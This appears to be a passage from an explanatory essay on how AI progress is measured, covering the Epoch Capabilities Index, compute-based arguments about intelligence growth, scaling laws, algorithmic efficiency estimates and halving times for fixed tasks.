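C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The equation has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with the benchmark as the opponent, except that Elo uses one slope for all players.

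The slope determines how fast scores rise as capability grows. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
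| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Unlike Elo points, ECI points have no fixed conversion into odds. Ten more ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, so doubling the odds takes a different number of points on each benchmark.

A program fits the equation by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. They gave the program no release dates or amounts of computing power, so the estimated capabilities rise over time even though the fit doesn't assume they do. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a single estimate. Its *Overview* gives the number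 of benchmarks as 41.

The fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common if other models link them through shared benchmarks. Take two benchmarks with a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%, which puts B two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore three units above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. If B's score on the harder benchmark were wrong, the estimated gap between A and C would be wrong too. With more models in common between the two benchmarks, one wrong score would affect the estimate less.

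The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore chose one benchmark, the language test WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150.

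### Why the values do not give a growth factor

The highest scores have risen steadily. The values below come from several editions of Epoch's data and shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
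| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the pace of progress since September 2024 has been 14 points a year. An earlier estimate of the recent pace was about 15. The uncertainty range for a single model's score can equal several months of progress. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

The ratio of two models' scores depends on how the scale is set, so it doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than the other. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is 1.33 times GPT-4's score of 125.8. If Epoch had set its anchors at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, every score would be 100 points lower, and the ratio would be 2.6. Similarly, GPT-5 scores 1.19 times as much as GPT-4 on the present scale, but 1.66 times as much on the WinoGrande scale, where Ho and colleagues scored the two models at 2.65 and 1.60.

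A doubling time computed from the index would be just as arbitrary. At 14 points a year, a score of 125.8 would double in nine years, but the same model's score of 25.8 on the lower scale would double in less than two.

Differences between scores depend less on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit, since many people have used both. GPT-6 Astra is 0.7 units above GPT-5 on all of these scales. The first unit took 29 months and the next 0.7 units took 13, so the pace rose from about 10 points a year to nearly 16. That comparison makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

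### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

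To test the link between the index and time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which they had both values. They then checked the line on the remaining models. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. This is good evidence that the index and METR's tasks measure something in common. It doesn't show that the index is linear in capability, because the fit uses the logarithm of the horizon. The same progress is linear in ECI points and exponential in hours, and a high correlation is no reason to prefer either as the true shape.

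The spacing of the scale depends largely on the assumed curve. With a logistic curve and a benchmark slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95% is one unit of capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first of these gains would represent more than three times as much capability as the last. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the benchmark scores can't show which spacing is right. The choice probably matters little for the trend over several years, since each model's score draws on benchmarks at different points of the curve, but it can change the gap between two neighbouring models.

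Both versions assume that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark could have a curve with its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and the index would be an ordinal scale.

This assumption affects whether progress looks steady. If progress slows but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last, the best models might still go from 20% to 80% on each one in about a year. The fit can distinguish this from steady progress on wider benchmarks only by using models tested on several benchmarks and translating their scores with the shared curve. Educational testers face a similar problem when they link exams for different school years, and their results can depend heavily on the linking method.

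The sets of models tested on different benchmarks don't overlap much. The scores Ho and colleagues used fill less than a fifth of their table of models and benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's extended version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), has a larger table with only 6% of the cells filled. Few models do well on the hardest benchmarks, so most of the scores on them lie on the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

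Ho and colleagues tested whether a few benchmarks were driving the trend by removing random subsets of benchmarks and refitting the model 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 of their units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, almost the same as the 0.55 they got from all the data. This suggests that the trend does not depend much on individual benchmarks. But every subset came from the same collection, so the test could not detect a bias in the whole collection.

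Such a bias is plausible because people choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. Epoch looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning the best models still have room to improve. Test makers also have little use for a benchmark that all current models pass or all fail. The index also depends on how results are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without measuring anything new.

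According to *Epoch AI*, a profile of the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

A related worry is that developers train their models to do well on particular tests, which would inflate their scores. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing 9 recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published results with 10 on which none had. Models were estimated to be 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of average progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. It suggests that any overall inflation is modest, though Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, optimise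 for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

Public reactions to new models also fit poorly with the claim that equal steps in the index are equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, they estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step feel smaller, and they warn that their early data are sparse. Impressions are a poor measure of capability, but no other test has shown that equal steps in the index are equal steps in capability.

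### The acceleration of 2024

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found the same break, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Extending the earlier trend therefore gives a forecast of about half as much progress a year as extending the later one.

The method that found the break often produces false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. The measured ratio of 1.95 is also just below the threshold of 2 they had set.

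Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in the fourth measure, WeirdML.

Epoch attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among other models has risen by 6. The estimated break comes five months before the first reasoning model, but a date estimated from scattered releases could easily be off by that much.

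The benchmarks changed at about the same time. More than half of those that Ho and colleagues list came out in April 2024 or later, and many of the new ones test coding, mathematics or multi-step reasoning. A change in the mix could make the index rise faster even if no ability improved faster. Suppose reasoning improves by a steady 16 points a year and factual knowledge by a steady 4. An index that weights them equally rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on reasoning to 80%, it rises by 13.6, an apparent acceleration of 36%. The ECI has no explicit weights, but adding many reasoning benchmarks has a similar effect.

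None of the evidence so far separates these two explanations cleanly. Reasoning models would pull ahead if they were better in general, but also if the tests had come to favour what they do well. Staying within one subject may make the mathematics index a fairer comparison, but Epoch's mathematics benchmarks also fall into two generations, with GSM8K and MATH from 2021, and a mock competition exam and the very hard FrontierMath from late 2024 and early 2025. METR's suite likewise combines sets of short and long tasks, so its agreement with the ECI may not be independent confirmation. WeirdML, the measure that showed no clear acceleration, avoids a change of mix because it is a single benchmark, but one benchmark is not enough to decide between the explanations.

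A better test would run one fixed set of old and new benchmarks on models from both sides of the break. Ho and colleagues' random subsets do not do this, because they leave the overall balance between old and new benchmarks about the same. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to think that reasoning models brought a real improvement but to treat the 90% figure as uncertain.

### Uneven ability profiles

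A single score captures a lot because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues' predictions have an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. One number could not predict results this well if coding and writing ability were unrelated, as in the opening example.

The remaining errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main dimensions in much the same data. The first is close to the ECI, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision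 and mathematics.

Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160. At 14 points a year, the difference is about four months of progress. The gap can be much larger for highly specialised models, which Epoch warns may get a low overall score despite being very capable in their own field.

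The index had no human baseline and no value that corresponded to human-level AI, according to a reply in a discussion of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A human baseline is hard to add because no single order of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles but hardly better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

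*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability model, by about thirty times the uncertainty in the comparison. In science, the best models of mid-2026 were above every human group, including committees of experts. On practical tasks, they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts.

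These placings depend partly on assumptions. With so few scores, repeated runs at first produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis and built in an expectation that each new release in a family of models would improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The axis for older tests has even less support, because no leading model has been tested on the benchmarks that define it most clearly.

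The four-axis model adds a test-taker's abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one, as with the arithmetic mean. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never converged. A mixed version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. Adding therefore works best with these data, but this is weak evidence about real jobs, because a sparse table of benchmark averages contains little information about how abilities combine in any one task.

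Whether people or machines score higher can also depend on how much time they are given. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a comparison on research-engineering tasks, taken from the 2025 Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Newer models have closed many such gaps, and Margondai and colleagues note that human advantages have been shrinking on one benchmark after another.

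The index omits some abilities. The 2026 edition of the same survey reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. None of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list involves a robot, so the ECI could keep rising by 14 points a year even if robots got no better at these tasks.

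## Computing power as a stand-in for intelligence

Since test scores do not give a growth factor, people who claim that machine intelligence doubles usually measure an input instead. This may be the number of transistors on a chip, the number of operations a computer performs each second, or training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Some use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

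Measures of computing power, such as transistor counts and training compute, have a true zero, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning, but they grow at different rates. Transistor counts have doubled about every two years. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an estimate that the training compute of landmark AI models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. Intelligence can't have been proportional to both measures, or it would have doubled every two years and every six months at the same time.

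The usual inference runs as follows:

1. Hardware doubles every two years.
2. Intelligence is proportional to hardware.
3. Therefore intelligence doubles every two years.

The claim about hardware has held up well historically, though Thorstad cites forecasters who expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. The proportionality claim is much harder to defend.

### A 33-million-fold increase

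Thorstad tests proportionality by applying it to the past. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or almost exactly 25 doublings. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He asks anyone who accepts it to provide a notion of intelligence that makes it true, and to show that intelligence in that sense has the effects that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on. Those forecasts assume that more intelligent machines are proportionally better at designing AI, and that a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person would have extraordinary powers.

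It is hard to find a definition of intelligence that allows a 33-million-fold increase and also gives reason to expect a machine to design better successors. One definition, which Thorstad does not discuss, is speed on a fixed task. Alan Turing's early chess algorithm looked two moves ahead, and working out each move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds per move. That is at least 180,000 times faster, but the algorithm would still look only two moves ahead. A 33-million-fold increase in speed is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to design better successors.

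Thorstad does not think the vagueness of "intelligence" settles the matter. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said one could replace the term with a composite of a hundred IQ tests, school exams and benchmarks, and ask whether scores on it will accelerate until they are far above human level.

No one has a ratio scale of intelligence, so the 33-million figure is more useful for showing that intelligence needs a definition than as evidence of how fast it grows. Thorstad's evidence for slower growth comes from measured performance.

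### Slower than hardware, but how much slower

Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows sublinearly with hardware, meaning that doubling the hardware less than doubles the intelligence. He adds that exponential growth in intelligence would then require hardware to grow faster than exponentially. That is true of some sublinear relations but not of others. Let H be the amount of hardware, starting at 1 and doubling every two years:

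| Relation | Formula | Intelligence after 50 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | I = H | 33.5 million times the start | 2 years |
| Square root | I = H^0.5 | about 5,800 times | 4 years |
| Fifth root | I = H^0.2 | 32 times | 10 years |
| Logarithmic | I = a + b · log₂ H | 25 equal steps above the start | Keeps getting longer |

The first three are power laws, of the form I = H^γ. With a power law, exponential growth in hardware always produces exponential growth in intelligence, and the doubling time for intelligence is the hardware's doubling time divided by γ. If the relation is logarithmic, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, so exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in intelligence. Thorstad's conclusion about faster-than-exponential hardware therefore holds only if the relation is logarithmic or close to it.

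Douglas and Verstyuk use a fifth root. They model AI research output Y as a product of computing capital K and the number of researchers L, with A standing for productivity:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

The exponents come from economic data, not from a fit to the AI data. In US research and development organisations, about 80% of the value added goes to staff, and in standard theory economists use that share to measure how much labour contributes. If computing doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every ten years, which is the rate found for papers and patents.

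Their benchmark index grew much faster, doubling about every two and a half to three years. One explanation they offer is that AI took a growing share of all computing. NVIDIA's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If the computing power available for AI doubled every six months, the same exponent would give a doubling of output every two and a half years. The match is encouraging, but the model has some freedom to fit either result because its prediction depends on the assumed growth rate of computing.

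### Performance against computing power in five fields

Thompson and colleagues collected records of computing power and performance in two games and three practical applications. For each one, they fitted a straight line to performance plotted against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
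|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Average error in temperature, three days ahead | 0.33 °F lower | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

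Equal gains therefore require ever larger increases in computing power. A chess program needs ten times the computing power to gain 242 points, 100 times to gain 484 and 1,000 times to gain 726. Falling chip prices long kept these increases affordable. Thompson and colleagues warn that if prices stop falling, the cost of each further gain will rise as steeply as the computing power it needs.

The way chess programs work helps explain the pattern. If each player has ten possible moves, each extra move of foresight multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six moves ahead means checking a million. In weather forecasting, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

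The evidence is strongest for chess. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, which is close to the later estimate. The protein-folding result is much weaker because Thompson and colleagues could get computing power figures from only five of about 200 papers.

The oil result comes from a single company, BP. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped the other three because their data were sparse or unreliable. They estimate that BP's success rate at a given level of computing power fell by 14 percentage points a year as the company used up the easier sites. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At the estimated rates, that growth would have added about 228 percentage points to the success rate, while the harder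 sites would have removed 294. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so neither estimate can be right as a separate effect over the whole period.

Algorithms improved while computers got faster, so part of the gain in a plot of performance against computing power comes from better algorithms. To show that computing power itself matters, Thompson and colleagues point to tests by engineers. The US weather agency, for instance, can let a forecast that normally runs for one hour run for two, to see what a machine twice as fast would add. Such tests show that extra computing power helps, but they do not confirm the exact figures in the table. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue needed far more hardware to reach that level a few years later.

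Thorstad cites these results as evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced "at best" linear growth in performance. For chess, growth was linear only on the Elo scale. Strength measured by the odds of winning grew exponentially, doubling each time computing power tripled.

He anticipates the objection that these are poor measures of intelligence, and invites critics to supply better ones that show consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, meets part of this challenge because it has grown exponentially, but it does not measure general intelligence either.

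### A scaling law in numbers

For language models, researchers have measured the relation more directly. They train models with different amounts of compute and record each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The results follow scaling laws, which are usually power laws. A simple one is:

L(C) = L₀ · (C / C₀)^(−0.05)

L₀ is the loss of a model trained with compute C₀. An exponent of 0.05 is close to early estimates for language models. If the loss starts at 3, it changes like this:

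| Training compute | Loss | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, or 20 doublings. That would take 40 years if compute doubles every two years, or ten years if it doubles every six months. Because the exponent is so small, each tenfold increase reduces the loss by nearly the same amount, so over a few factors of ten the power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithm.

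Thorstad notes in a footnote that the leading scaling laws fall short of the proportionality that Chalmers needs for exponential growth in intelligence. He adds that most researchers who study these laws doubt that current growth can continue, and that a shortage of one input, such as data, can hold a model back even if compute is plentiful.

### Small gains on a test and large gains in use

The best reply to this evidence is that a small gain on a test may be a large gain in what a system can do. In the example above, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.33. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next word rises from 5% to 6.9%. These gains multiply over a passage of 100 words, making the whole passage nearly 150 trillion times more probable. The same improvement is therefore an 11% fall in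 loss and a 150-trillion-fold rise in probability, and neither figure is its "real" size.

Small gains also matter more near a threshold. A chess program rated 200 points below the world champion has an expected score of 24% in a match, and one rated 200 points above has an expected score of 76%. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that 400-point gain takes about 45 times the computing power. The next 45-fold increase raises the expected score only from 76% to 97%. The practical effect of extra computing power therefore depends on where a system starts.

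This reply weakens Thorstad's argument, because linear gains on a test do not prove that intelligence grows slowly. But it does not support the claim that intelligence doubles with hardware, which still needs a scale for measuring intelligence and a reason to prefer that scale.

Yudkowsky writes that if returns were logarithmic, an AI that spends work w on improving itself would gain only log(w), and reinvesting that gain would bring it to log(w + log(w)). If w is a million and the logarithm is base 10, the first result is 6 and the second is 6.0000026. Self-improvement would stop almost at once, and millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would accomplish only slightly more than a single copy.

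Yudkowsky counters with an argument from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in cognition did not require exponentially more natural selection. He calls this version greatly oversimplified. It also provides no scale for judging whether the two steps were equally large, and the time available to natural selection is a poor guide to the returns from adding computer chips.

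### Research effort and Bostrom's argument

Another argument for rapid growth looks at how much work each improvement takes. As Thorstad reports, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this formula in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom asks his readers to suppose that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he considers in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so the effort per unit must be halving. If the machine later does the design work itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, the growth changes form:

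constant effort: dI/dt = k · I

effort proportional to intelligence: dI/dt = c · I²

The first equation gives exponential growth, while the second gives hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

Thorstad answers that Bostrom misreads the history, because doubling a computer's capacity does not double its intelligence and the research effort was not constant. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up Moore's law therefore took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, which means that effort doubled about every ten years.

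Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug development shows the same pattern. After adjusting for inflation, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

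The eighteen-fold rise does not by itself defeat Bostrom's argument, because his recalcitrance is the effort per unit, while the eighteen-fold figure is for the effort per doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start. It took eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 160,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, the exponent in Bostrom's second equation would drop from 2 to about 1.8, but growth would still be hyperbolic.

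Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his claim that intelligence is not proportional to hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteen-fold. Bostrom's model would then give slower-than-exponential growth.

The AI researcher Jaime Sevilla made a related objection in a discussion of *Summary* (Harris, 2024), an outline of Thorstad's paper. He pointed out that standard models of economic growth can produce hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns to research, if AI can take over most economically useful tasks and the resulting output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, that they were one of his five reasons for doubt, and that his paper was about machine intelligence, not economic growth.

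A commenter on another outline of the paper, also called *Summary*, suggested leaving intelligence out of the argument. If investment in AI research lowers the price of a researcher-year fast enough, the total amount of research could grow hyperbolically. An advantage of this version is that researcher-years can be counted. It supports a claim about how much intellectual work machines do but, as the commenter accepted, doesn't show that any machine will be orders of magnitude smarter than a person.

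### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Effective compute is an attempt to count software improvements in the same unit as hardware. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a developer who adopts it triples its effective compute without buying any chips. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and doubles in just over three months.

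These ratios are real, but each holds only for a particular result and older method. A new method might save two-thirds of the operations in a small training run and nine-tenths in a large one, so the gain would be threefold in the small run and tenfold in the large one. Better training data might halve the compute needed for a given score in mathematics and make no difference to translation. Twice the effective compute also does not mean twice the intelligence, because scaling laws apply to effective compute too.

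Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for a fixed result halves every | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From prediction of text | about 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 times |
| From benchmark scores | about 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months | 36 times |
| Catch-up, low | 16 times | 3 months | 256 times |
| Catch-up, high | 60 times | 2 months | 3,600 times |

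The estimates differ partly because each holds a different result fixed. Better data or extra training on reasoning and coding can raise benchmark scores even if a model becomes only slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Benchmark estimates therefore include some improvements that text-prediction estimates leave out. The benchmark estimate is also very uncertain. An annual gain of 1 would mean no algorithmic progress, while an annual gain of 50 would mean a 2,500-fold improvement in two years. Developers have added compute and improved their algorithms at the same time, so the two contributions are hard to separate.

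Catch-up estimates start from a capability that some model already has and measure how quickly the compute needed to match it falls. Later developers have an easier task than the first because they know the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the answers of stronger models. A catch-up rate can therefore help estimate how soon a smaller developer could match today's best models. But multiplying it by the growth in the largest training runs would overstate progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from.

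## Halving the time a fixed task takes

Task-time halving tracks the time needed to reach a fixed result, much as estimates of algorithmic progress track the computation needed. Saying that a machine now does a task in half the time doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but it does require specifying which time has halved.

### What has to stay the same

Suppose a company claims that its system takes half as long to translate a contract as it did two years ago. The claim has a definite meaning only if the two contracts are equally long and difficult and the two translations are equally good. The system may produce a draft with twenty mistakes much faster than a draft with none.

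The company also has to say what equipment it used. If it ran the old and new software on the same chip, the whole improvement comes from software. If it spent the same amount of money both times, the improvement includes any fall in the price of computing. If it used whatever machines it owned, the improvement may come only from buying more of them. In the public GPT-2 speed contests, contestants race to train a small language model to a set score on the same hardware, so a new record reflects better software.

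The last condition is which time to count. A job that runs for one hour on 100 chips takes one hour by the clock but uses 100 chip-hours, and one figure can fall while the other rises. For training, the count can cover only the final run or also include the trial runs before it. A developer who makes 1,000 trial runs to find settings that cut the final run from two hours to one saves time overall only if many others reuse those settings.

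### Chips, algorithms and parallel machines

The time for a computing task can be written as:

T = W / (N · s · e)

W is the number of operations that the method needs, N is the number of chips, and s is the speed of one chip in operations per second. The efficiency e is the fraction of that speed that remains when the chips work together, since they spend some of their time exchanging data. In this invented example, all the factors change over two years:

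| | At the start | Two years later | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed (W) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 times |
| Speed of one chip (s) | 10¹⁴ per second | 2 × 10¹⁴ per second | 2 times |
| Chips (N) and efficiency (e) | 10 at 100% | 40 at 90% | 3.6 times |
| Time | 2 hours | 5 minutes 33 seconds | 21.6 times |

A 21.6-fold speedup over two years is 4.4 halvings, or one every 5.4 months. With the original ten chips, the speedup would have been sixfold and the halving time 9.3 months. Better algorithms alone would have halved the time about every 15 months. All three rates correctly describe the same period. The user's bill fell less than the time did, because the chip-hours needed for the job fell only from 20 to 3.7.

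The factors are not always this easy to separate. A method that needs fewer operations can still run slowly if it is poorly suited to the available chips, and some methods are hard to divide among many machines.

### Matching a 2012 image classifier

The best-known series with a fixed target comes from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used as the target the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. AlexNet labeled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and the version they trained had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that score, and counted the operations this took.

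By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a reported halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain. The savings came partly from fewer passes through the training images and partly from fewer operations per pass. GoogLeNet, for example, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each one took more than twice as many operations, so its overall gain was 4.3-fold.

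The measured gain depends on some details of the procedure. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. That would lengthen the halving time by less than two months, so the choice of stopping point affects the halving time less than the total gain. Hernandez and Brown also made the networks' learning rate fall more smoothly during training, which often multiplied the measured efficiency by two to four.

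They made rougher estimates for other tasks:

| Task and standard | Fewer operations | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling, AlexNet (2012) | 44 times | 7 years | 16 months |
| Image labelling, ResNet-50 | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, Seq2Seq | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, GNMT | 9 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
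| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

The figures for Go and the video game Dota 2 each come largely from one research group improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing them with the longer series. If the compute needed for a task halved every 25 days, it would fall by a factor of about 25,000 within a year.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate a faster rate for image labelling, with the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet halving about every nine months. They argue that a target as low as AlexNet's tends to understate progress. Hernandez and Brown had checked for this by using the higher ResNet-50 standard, and were surprised to get almost the same rate. But the tenfold saving they found over four years implies a halving time of about 14 months, compared with 17 at AlexNet's standard,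 which would make progress slightly faster at the higher standard. The difference between Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate and Hernandez and Brown's may mean little, since the 95% interval around the nine-month estimate runs from 4 to 25 months.

All these figures count operations, so they leave out faster chips and better use of them. Training cost reflects both. In the DawnBench contest, the cost of training a network to the ResNet-50 standard fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. That 184-fold drop came from better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and less idle time. Another year at that pace would have cut the cost to seven cents, so the trend could hardly have continued.

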